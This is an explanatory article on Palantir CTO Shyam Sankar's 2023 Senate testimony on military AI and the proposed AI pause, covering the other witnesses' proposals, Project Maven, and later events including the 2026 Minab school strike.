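# Shyam Sankar's 2023 Senate testimony on military AI and the proposed AI pause

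## The hearing, its witnesses and the letter that asked for a pause

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American software company that sells to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. On 19 April 2023 he testified to a United States Senate subcommittee about the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), alongside Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND and Josh Lospinoso of the cybersecurity company Shift5. Sankar urged the Department of Defense to adopt AI much faster. When a senator asked him about a proposed pause in AI development, he said it would give America's adversaries an advantage. The proposal came from an open letter, here called the pause letter, that the non-profit Future of Life Institute had published in March.

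The technology at issue was mainly the large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. The best-known example that spring was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. The pause letter was about training, which means building a new model and, for the largest ones, takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Sankar's testimony was mostly about fielding, which means giving an existing model to its users, in this case soldiers and military staff.

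### The subcommittee and the session

The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity is one of seven subcommittees of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In 2023 it had nine members and was responsible for policies and programmes on cyber forces, operations and capabilities, according to the committee's *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress*. It also oversees U.S. Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officers. Its remit does not name AI, but the subcommittee had been interested in it for some years. It had supported the creation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress set up through the 2019 defence authorisation act. Matheny had been a commissioner, and Lospinoso built much of his testimony on the commission's findings.

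The stenographic record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists five senators as present. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, presided. The others were Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the senior Republican; Gary Peters and Jacky Rosen, both Democrats; and Eric Schmitt, a Republican. Rosen does not speak in the transcript, which matches the trade publication MeriTalk's count of four members who took part in the questioning. Manchin left before the end, and Rounds closed the session.

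The hearing lasted 76 minutes, from 9:32 to 10:48 a.m., including three opening statements and all the questions. Manchin had also wanted to hear from Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models, about how it manages that data, but he said scheduling had prevented it. No company at the forefront of training large language models sent a witness either.

Manchin's own concern was regulation. He recalled that the internet dated from 1983 but Congress did not pass Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, until 1996. He did not want Congress to be that late again, so he asked the witnesses to form a team and send the subcommittee proposals within 30 to 60 days, as a start on legislation. The pause was a side topic in a hearing about how the military should use AI and what rules should govern it.

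### The three witnesses

Palantir's software brings an organisation's scattered data together so that staff can search it, analyse it and act on it, increasingly with the help of AI models. Sankar named two commercial customers at the hearing, the insurer AIG and a firm that the stenographer wrote down as "AVUS", probably the aircraft maker Airbus. He complained that he could give these companies more advanced AI than he could bring to the Army and the Air Force. In his written statement, *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (2023), Sankar placed his company's software "on the front lines of the digital transformation of warfare". He had visited Ukraine two months earlier and drew on what he saw there. His central recommendation, which he called field-to-learn, was to give AI to military users early and improve it through their use, instead of perfecting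 it first.

The main American success stories in that statement are Army Vantage, a platform that joins data from across the US Army and has tens of thousands of users, and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that applies AI to military imagery and targeting. Sankar's company, Palantir, supplies software to both, which the statement doesn't mention. Sankar also advised the Pentagon to buy AI from commercial firms in most cases rather than build its own, a policy that would have enlarged Palantir's market. None of this shows that he was wrong, and a supplier may well know better than anyone how the Pentagon buys software.

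Matheny was president and chief executive of RAND, a non-profit that researches public policy. RAND manages four federally funded research centres, three for the Department of Defense and one for the Department of Homeland Security. Much of Matheny's earlier career had been in government. *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his written statement, lists posts at the White House National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and as assistant director of national intelligence. He had also directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for the intelligence agencies. According to a footnote, the opinions in the statement were his own and not RAND's. At the hearing he called for the strictest regulation of any witness, a licensing regime under which the government must approve AI models above a set size or capability before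 anyone deploys or shares them.

Lospinoso, who had served in the military, was co-founder and chief executive of Shift5, which FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* describes as a data and cybersecurity analytics company based in Arlington. In the defence act for fiscal year 2016, Congress had required the Pentagon to assess the cyber vulnerabilities of its weapon systems, and he and his colleagues spent considerable time studying those systems. In *Outside perspectives to inform understanding of the state of Artificial Intelligence*, Lospinoso wrote that their findings deeply unsettled them and that a mobile phone looked like a fortress next to a weapon system. He wanted Congress to require and fund the collection of data from every major weapon system. That is close to his company's business, so the caution about Sankar's commercial interest also applies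 to him.

All three witnesses described current models as brittle, meaning they tend to work well on familiar cases and fail badly just outside them. Sankar and Matheny also recommended red teaming, which is deliberately attacking or stress-testing a system to find out how it fails.

### The pause letter

In the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium.

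The signatories wanted a pause because, they said, labs were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether society should accept a flood of machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs and a possible loss of control over civilisation. They objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

Labs and independent experts were to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would then audit. A system that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were meanwhile to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, marking AI-generated content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs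 about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that these measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It mainly hoped the pause would lead competing companies to stop and agree on how to proceed more safely.

The letter also asked for six months as a minimum. The Future of Life Institute's later policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), changed the request to a pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure safety. This condition has no end date and is considerably more demanding than a fixed six-month break.

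Other terms in the letter were vague. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days after his article, the institute partly answered the first problem. Its staff wrote that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

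The letter's signatories expressly ruled out a pause on AI development in general. They wanted work on existing systems to continue, to make them safer and more accurate. The institute later added that the call did not cover the use of systems already on the market and concerned "a very small pool of actors".

The letter contains nothing about armed forces, weapons or defence, and has no exemption for them. On a plain reading, a military laboratory that wanted to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 would have had to stop like any other lab, but the Pentagon could have kept fielding existing models. The larger effect on the military would have been indirect, because Sankar wanted the Pentagon to build its own language models on top of commercial ones, and a pause would have delayed the next generation of those. The institute gave its views on weapons elsewhere. In the FAQs, it said it supported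 arms control for autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and in the policy paper it warned that AI could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the heads of several non-profit groups. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The total was 27,565 by 5 May and later reached 31,810. People maliciously added some false names early on, before the institute had checks in place.

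That list of prominent names includes the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, a few research scientists at Google's laboratory DeepMind, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were among the few able to train a model beyond GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gives the same starting date. The press took up the letter on 29 March, after somebody shared the text on social media before the embargo ended. Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* wrongly dates the letter to 12 April. It probably confused the letter with the policy paper of that date, which is linked and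 dated on the letter's page.

### How the letter reached the hearing

Rounds, who led the Senate's AI caucus for the Republicans, raised the proposed pause at the hearing, having already taken a position on it. On the day the letter made the news, he told Fox News that a pause could leave the United States "six months to a year" behind its adversaries unless China showed evidence of doing the same. He granted that the signatories were very bright and that their proposal left room to improve existing systems, but he doubted that anyone could enforce it on other countries. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, thought the country should be cautious when leading figures in technology were raising an alarm, and the Republican JD Vance was also inclined to side with those figures.

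Three weeks later Rounds mentioned "calls to pause" AI development in his opening remarks, as something Congress had to balance against the demand for more research. In his first round of questions, he described a letter from fairly well-respected experts and industry leaders who wanted "a pause in AI development", without naming the institute. He said he saw a greater risk in stopping while near-peer competitors leapt ahead. He asked whether competitors could be expected to take a break, and what would happen if America slowed down while Congress worked on policy and the rest of the world carried on.

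Rounds had acknowledged the letter's limits to Fox News, but at the hearing he mentioned neither the six-month term nor the restriction to models more powerful than GPT-4. The witnesses were therefore answering a question about AI development as a whole. Rounds also told them his own view just before they answered, and all three opposed a pause.

Neither Sankar's written statement nor his opening remarks mention a pause or the letter. He comes closest in the written statement, when he warns that "we cannot delay the process of investing in our own armed services", but he is discussing modernising the Pentagon's data systems, not training larger models. He gave his position on the pause in a single reply of fewer than 200 words. He asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", a period that Rounds had not mentioned, which shows that he knew the letter's terms.

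FCW credited Sankar with saying that a pause would be difficult to implement at home and abroad, but the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript shows that Matheny and Lospinoso made that argument. Matheny doubted that any international agreement could be verified, and Lospinoso called a pause impracticable. Sankar's reply was about losing an advantage and whose AI would become the world's standard.

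## Sankar's case for putting AI into military use quickly

The proposed AI pause took up only a few minutes of the hearing. Sankar spent most of his testimony on the years the Pentagon takes to adopt software that businesses already use every day.

### Ukraine and field-to-learn

Sankar's main evidence was Ukraine. In his written statement, he claimed that the Ukrainians had cut the time needed to buy and deploy new battlefield software from years and months to weeks and days. At the hearing, he said they did in days what could take years in the United States. He also believed that this software had helped Ukraine resist a much stronger opponent. He did not name a system or give dates for any case, so nobody can check the claim about speed from his testimony.

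The evidence for the scale of Ukraine's use of AI is firmer than the evidence for its speed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, who said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. But Russia also uses AI to process data and select targets, so the technology alone cannot explain why Ukraine held out.

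It is also unclear how much of the lesson applies to the United States. A country fighting off an invasion will put up with faulty software if the alternative is worse, and its soldiers find the faults quickly because they use the software in combat. The Pentagon in 2023 did not have the same need or the same feedback. Sankar thought the need was the same, because he believed the country's survival depended on adopting AI. When Senator Schmitt asked what kept him up at night, he said it was whether the country had the will to treat adoption as a matter of survival.

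Sankar proposed field-to-learn as a way to reach a similar pace in peacetime. Developers give the AI to a group of users for their ordinary work, correct the model as those users find faults, and then extend the improved system to larger groups. He compared this with self-driving cars, where he thought the most successful companies had added autonomy a little at a time.

In his opening remarks, Sankar likened the method to "throwing ourselves off the deep end". This made it sound bolder than the written version, in which a small group encounters the system's faults before a large one depends on it. That staging is much of what makes the method defensible.

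Sankar argued that the military should start early because developers learn things from use that they cannot learn beforehand. He said people had discovered through Maven's algorithms that their data "was garbage", and he urged the senators not to wait for perfect data. A mistake would do far more harm in some of the uses he suggested than in others. They ranged from office tasks, such as searching documents and writing code, to assessing the damage from strikes and improving the targeting of the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, an armoured vehicle that the Army was planning.

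### Project Maven as the model

The Pentagon began Project Maven because its analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described soldiers who stared at footage for 16 hours a day and grew tired and distracted, according to Pirate Wires. Google designed the early software. It withdrew in 2018 under pressure from employees who were wary of helping the Pentagon, and Palantir took over the work, according to Defense One (2026). At the hearing, Schmitt was still angry about Google's withdrawal. He pointed out that Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in 2017 and kept it open after leaving Maven.

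The name Maven now refers to both a government programme and its main software platform, the Maven Smart System. CSIS, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the two in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The programme also includes other work, such as software that recognises targets automatically. Palantir is the platform's prime software integrator. The platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans, according to Air Force Times.

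Sankar told the senators that Maven was the Pentagon's most successful early AI programme, and he credited much of that success to field-to-learn. He offered no figures on its accuracy or on harm to civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the military's early experiments with AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased after the Americans introduced AI to their targeting, and he found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The increase is a reason to doubt that Maven had proved itself in targeting by the time Sankar held it up as the model. It doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed.

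### The "market failure" and the money

Sankar blamed the slow pace on what he called a market failure. He said commercial firms were ready to supply AI but often stood idle while the government insisted on starting from scratch. As an example, he said that in April 2023 the military could not use any of the leading large language models on a secret or top-secret network.

Economists usually use the term "market failure" when private firms supply too little of something useful or too much of something harmful. Matheny used it in this sense when he advised the government to focus on work that companies would neglect. Sankar was instead describing a failure by the government as a buyer, which it could correct by changing how it buys.

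Sankar wanted the Pentagon to buy AI from commercial firms in most cases. He wanted it to make more use of contracting rules written for software and of "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. He also wanted it to simplify the authority to operate, the security approval that software needs before it can run on a government network. For classified work, he expected the military to take commercial language models and train them further on its own data.

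Sankar gave two figures for the cost, both as shares of the defence budget. Congress had authorised about $817 billion for the Department of Defense in fiscal year 2023. He thought a tenth of a percent, which comes to about $817 million, was enough to bring cutting-edge commercial technology to the troops. He also wanted "at least 5 percent", which comes to about $41 billion, for capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request of the previous month included $1.8 billion for AI. The smaller sum was modest and answered a specific need, as Sankar mentioned it directly after the gap in classified language models. He did not list what the larger sum would buy, so it is better read as a statement of ambition than as a budget.

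Sankar cited the computer chip as a precedent. He said the US government bought 95 percent of all integrated circuits in the late 1960s. That figure is about right for the early 1960s but wrong for the end of the decade. In sales data that the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the government's share was about 94 percent in 1963 and fell to about 37 percent by 1968.

The correction matters because the government's share fell as commercial buyers arrived. The government was the first customer for chips, when few businesses could afford them, and its orders for missiles and spacecraft helped manufacturers bring the price down. Language models already had plenty of commercial customers in 2023. The Pentagon could still become a large buyer, but it could no longer be the first, and Sankar assumed that business was ahead when he advised buying commercially.

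### Palantir's interest in the advice

Palantir, whose software was used in both of Sankar's success stories, wanted easier commercial buying. Fortune (2025) reports that it and other defence start-ups had long argued for an overhaul of Pentagon procurement, which they said favoured entrenched contractors with inferior products. Sankar made a similar complaint to the senators in 2023, saying that the government too often gave established contractors projects they could never complete. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, expected the Trump administration's drive for efficiency to help the company.

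Palantir's experience as a supplier makes Sankar's testimony more credible, and some of his claims were easy to check. Any official with access to a secret network could have confirmed whether it had a language model. His claims about results are harder to assess. He wrote, for instance, that Army Vantage had saved the Army billions of dollars, partly by helping staff decide which unspent commitments to review first, but he gave no calculation. His account of the obstacles is therefore more credible than his account of the benefits.

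### How the advice has fared

The Pentagon has since done much of what Sankar recommended. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that they would offer Anthropic's language model, Claude, to defence agencies in a computing environment approved for secret data. According to Defense One, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, by the time the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026.

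After a dispute over Anthropic's safeguards for military AI, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and stopped using its products, including Claude. Sankar told CBS in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI and that the change had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the military now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves.

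Palantir sells the platform on which military users switch between these models, so Sankar had a reason to play down the disruption. If he is right, the quick replacement supports his advice to buy from a competitive market. The dispute also showed that following this advice has a drawback, because commercial suppliers may object to what the military does with their products. Maven has now lost two important suppliers after such disputes, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026.

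The Maven Smart System has grown quickly. Palantir announced a new contract with the Army Research Laboratory in September 2024, and Air Force Times puts the value of its Maven contract at $1.3 billion. NATO acquired a version in 2025. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, moved to make Maven a "program of record", an established programme with regular funding. He also required every branch of the military to adopt it by September 2026.

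Contracts and user numbers show that the Pentagon wanted the software, but they don't show whether it has improved military decisions. The war with Iran has been the software's largest test so far.

### Faster strikes in Iran

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026 with a joint American and Israeli attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

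Sankar presented the campaign as a success for AI. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he predicts that people will remember it as the first large combat operation that AI really drove. In October, he told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person could do it with AI in four hours.

If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent 4,000 hours on the plan, or four hours per strike. The new figure comes to about 14 seconds per strike. These are Sankar's own numbers for a product his company sells, and he may not have been counting the earlier work of finding and vetting targets. Nobody can check a target in 14 seconds, so a planner working at that pace has to rely on other people having checked it and on the data being up to date.

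Faster planning has not brought a quick victory either. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths before the local prosecutor announced a final figure of 156 in April. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according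 to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Bloomberg published an investigation of the strike in September. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. American databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. For years, satellite images had shown a playground and walls separating the school from the base. Some intelligence analysts noticed the change, but the information never reached the main targeting database. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

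People missed several chances to catch the error. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from the outdated records without comparing them with current images. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab relays in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.

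The underlying mistake was thus an outdated record, which could have led to the same strike without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence databases failed to show that it had moved. Maven was also nearly nine years old by 2026, so the Minab strike was not a case of soldiers receiving an untried tool.

The Minab case is more relevant to speed, which Sankar has presented as a main benefit of military AI. He argued in 2023 that using AI would expose bad data. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software did alert its users to old data before Minab, but people in a hurry went ahead anyway. Such alerts only help if somebody has the time and the duty to act on them.

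In the October interview, in which the host also raised Minab, Sankar denied that AI picks targets and described targeting as a process. Pentagon officials also say that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a human made the final decision on the school. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's report, because a commander can approve a target that software has recommended. It remains unclear how closely anyone examined this target.

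More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether AI had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry that might answer that question. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had by then testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

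Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases.

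These repairs follow the field-to-learn pattern, since developers changed the system after a fault appeared in use. The method works well where mistakes do little harm, as when a document search returns the wrong file and the user tries again. In air strikes the first mistake may kill people, so developers need to find as many faults as they can beforehand. They could have looked for this one before the war by comparing the military's existing target lists with recent satellite images.

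## What Matheny and Lospinoso proposed, and the rules each witness accepted

Sankar wanted American soldiers to have AI sooner. Matheny worried more that hostile users would develop cyber and biological weapons with large models, most likely models stolen from American companies or built on American chips. Lospinoso talked mainly about the weapons the Pentagon already owned, which he thought needed AI but could not use it.

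### Matheny's controls on chips, customers and models

Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A country without these chips has trouble training large models. In his written statement, Matheny asked for strong export controls, with an exception for harmless uses if somebody could slow the chips down remotely. He did not explain who would control this mechanism or how they would notice misuse, and it would be an obvious target for hackers. He also suggested research on controls inside the chip that would prevent anyone from training large models without security safeguards. He listed this among his "moon shots", so he did not regard it as ready to use.

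Matheny also wanted the government to know who was building large models. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. Companies would have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). If a calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the training threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. The reporting requirement would not have stopped anyone from training a model.

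Companies that lack their own chips rent computing power from cloud providers. Matheny wanted these providers to screen their customers, much as banks check who is opening an account. He proposed that the Pentagon's cloud contracts require this screening for every customer who wanted to train a large model, including those with no link to the military. Because the big providers want the Pentagon's business, the requirement could have covered much of the American market without a new law. It would not have covered foreign providers or anyone with enough chips of their own.

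The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers would have required the same screening and cybersecurity strong enough to keep models from being stolen. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. For the same reason, Matheny wanted to stop companies from openly releasing models that adversaries could misuse.

Matheny's licensing regime went furthest of the proposals. Developers would have had to guarantee a model's security before deploying it. He raised the idea only in answer to questions, not in his written statement, and named no agency, threshold or test. In the statement, he did call for research into general methods of evaluating AI systems before deployment, which a licensing agency would need. His call for research implies that these methods were not yet good enough.

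### Lospinoso on weapons data and cybersecurity

Lospinoso's first claim was that most major weapon systems were not ready for AI. An aircraft or a submarine contains dozens or hundreds of small computers, which produce data every second. He told Senator Peters that the vast majority of this data "evaporates into the ether". Sometimes nobody had paid for recording equipment. In other cases, he said, the main defence contractors locked up the data so they could sell more products and services based on it. According to his written statement, some contracts prevented the Pentagon from extracting data from its own weapons.

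Without these records, developers have little data to train a model that could, for example, predict when an engine part will fail. Lospinoso wanted Congress to require and fund this data collection. He also said that weapons needed more computing power on board and a way to send terabytes of data from the field to the cloud.

People who weren't selling a solution also complained about lost data. Manchin opened the hearing by saying the Pentagon should own the data from its missions and be able to use it across all its systems. Matheny thought the United States collected more military data than any other country but was not fully using it.

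Lospinoso also claimed that the Pentagon could not secure its weapons against cyberattack without AI. Engineers designed some older systems on the assumption that they would stay cut off from outside networks, but many weapons now have radio links, and mechanics connect laptops to them for maintenance. The components accept whatever messages they receive, and replacing them all would take too long and cost too much. The remaining option is to monitor the messages for signs of an attack. There are far too many for people to read, so software has to separate malicious messages from normal ones.

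This is a good argument for automated monitoring, but it does not show that security is impossible without AI. Lospinoso recommended access controls, software updates and planning for incidents, none of which need AI. He wrote that several algorithms were already very good at detecting attacks on weapon systems, but he gave no detection rates or numbers of false alarms. False alarms matter because a crew that gets too many will soon ignore them.

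### Where the witnesses disagreed

The three witnesses were polite and often said that they agreed with one another. Their advice was less compatible than this suggests.

Lospinoso wanted developers to secure AI models before deploying them broadly. He said the builders of the internet had thought about function first and security later, and that the country was still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the consequences. He described two kinds of attack on AI. Data poisoning involves altering the data a model learns from. An adversarial attack involves altering the input to a trained model, for instance by putting a few dots on a stop sign so that a self-driving car mistakes it for a green light.

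Sankar thought the Pentagon would understand such weaknesses only by adopting AI and trying to break it. He compared this with cybersecurity, where defenders learn as much from attacking their own systems as from guarding them. But a red team can attack a model before any soldier depends on it, so red teaming alone doesn't justify deploying early. Early use is better at exposing faults that arise in daily work, such as when staff ask questions the developers never expected.

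Lospinoso and Sankar also disagreed less than it sounded, because Lospinoso objected to broad deployment and Sankar's field-to-learn method starts with a small group of users. Neither said who should decide when a model was ready for a larger group, or on what evidence.

The witnesses also differed over data. When Manchin asked whether data mattered more than algorithms, Matheny compared data, algorithms and computing power to the legs of a stool. Sankar replied that nobody should build one leg first, which was why he advised against waiting for perfect data. Yet in his written statement, Sankar first recommended investing in digital platforms and data infrastructure. He wrote that many parts of the Pentagon needed a significant overhaul of this infrastructure "before they can leverage more advanced AI capabilities".

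Funding data work and AI projects at the same time could reconcile the two positions, with early projects showing which data need repair. This works for office records, which exist but are often messy, but not for the weapons Lospinoso discussed, because no algorithm can find faults in data that nobody recorded. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells both data platforms and AI, so it stood to gain whichever came first.

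Sankar also doubted that Congress could solve the problem by ordering everyone to share data. He called such a mandate "great in theory", but said offices would share their data only if they could control who saw it and for what purpose.

Lospinoso said that knowledge of AI algorithms would spread through academic papers and theses, so guarding models would only gain time. He thought America's lasting advantage was its data. Of the witnesses' disagreements, this one had the most serious consequences for Matheny's plan but got the least attention. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave Lospinoso's view some support in January 2025 when it openly released a strong model, which no American licence could have prevented. Matheny could reply that a delay is still useful if defenders use it to prepare.

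### The rules Sankar would accept

Sankar told Manchin that he would "welcome a regulatory approach", because nobody could use AI without trusting it. He described current models as seemingly magical in familiar territory and "moronic" just outside it. He thought regulation should establish where a model works and where it behaves unexpectedly. He also thought that model makers should keep testing as they upgrade their products, and that the standards should differ between health care and defence.

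His written statement lists technical requirements to go with this. The Pentagon should be able to trace where its data and models come from, track versions, test them continuously, and keep an audit trail so that it can hold people accountable. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use the trail to establish which version of the software was in use and what information it had.

Sankar also offered ethical principles for military and civilian AI. He said developers should understand the conditions in which people will use their systems. AI should "augment rather than replace human intelligence" and be compatible with fundamental rights and with domestic and international law, including the law of war. He argued that ethical AI was usually also more effective, and that adversaries would write the rules if the United States did not.

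These principles do not say whether a person must approve each strike, which is the hardest military question. Sankar also did not propose a regulator, penalties or a point at which the government could forbid a deployment. He wanted rules for each use of AI, while Matheny wanted the government to control the most capable models whatever their use. Sankar never said whether he would accept Matheny's licensing regime.

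### Manchin's request for ideas

The proposals Manchin had requested from the witnesses were due between 19 May and 18 June 2023. The witnesses may have replied privately, but no joint proposal appears to be public.

The senators did pursue some of the same subjects that year. In October, Manchin and Rounds introduced *S. 3004* (2023), a bill on the control and management of the Pentagon's data. The bill was close to what Manchin had said at the hearing, though he already held that view before the witnesses spoke. Rounds also worked on an AI amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. He told Fox News that its proposals were based on recommendations from an AI commission's report, not on the hearing.

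The authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2023 required the Pentagon to study the vulnerabilities of military AI and to develop a "bug bounty" programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in large AI models. Both measures resemble the red teaming that Sankar and Matheny recommended.

### Reporting, screening and chip controls after 2023

President Biden adopted a version of Matheny's reporting rule six months after the hearing. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the results of their safety tests and the measures they took against theft. The threshold for training runs was close to Matheny's, but the one for computing clusters was much higher, at 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with Matheny's 1,000 chips.

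As the law firm Covington (2023) noted, the order relied mainly on the Defense Production Act for its testing and reporting requirements, as Matheny had advised. Opponents soon attacked the order on this point. Nine months after hearing Matheny propose this use of the law, Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a member from South Carolina asked what test results had to do with defence production and called the rule "executive overreach". The attorneys general of 20 states also thought the rule was illegal.

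President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the courts never settled the question. A reporting requirement in a new act of Congress would have been much harder to remove.

Biden's order also covered cloud customers, but more narrowly than Matheny had wanted. According to the White House's *House Document 118-75*, it used emergency powers against cyberattacks to impose record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreign customers. Matheny's proposal covered all customers and worked through Pentagon contracts. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office.

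Export controls on chips have lasted longer, though the government has not always enforced them firmly. Biden tightened them in October 2023. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved customers in China. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the administration had added no companies to its trade blacklist since October 2025, although officials had approved more than 100 for listing. The official in charge reportedly wanted to avoid angering China.

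DeepSeek was one of the companies awaiting listing. Anthropic has accused it of trying to extract capabilities illicitly from Claude. A company can do this without stealing any files, by asking a model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Protecting the files is not enough, so Matheny's advice that developers also screen their customers has become more relevant.

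### The subcommittee's hearing in March 2025

Rounds, the chairman, and Rosen, the senior Democrat, were the only senators present when the subcommittee held another hearing on AI on 25 March 2025. The witnesses came from RAND, the language-model company Cohere, and Scale AI, which had missed the 2023 hearing. Manchin in 2023 and Rounds in 2025 both opened by speaking of the need to adopt AI quickly. But Manchin's first question was how Congress could avoid repeating the mistakes it had made with the internet, while Rounds first asked how to stay aware of the dangers without slowing down, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

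None of the witnesses proposed a licensing regime, although RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had called for licences two years earlier. Jim Mitre, also of RAND, warned that future AI might help non-experts develop dangerous weapons or even act beyond human control, and he wanted the government to plan for such cases. When Rosen asked about guardrails, he recommended better tests of what models can do and left regulation to the government.

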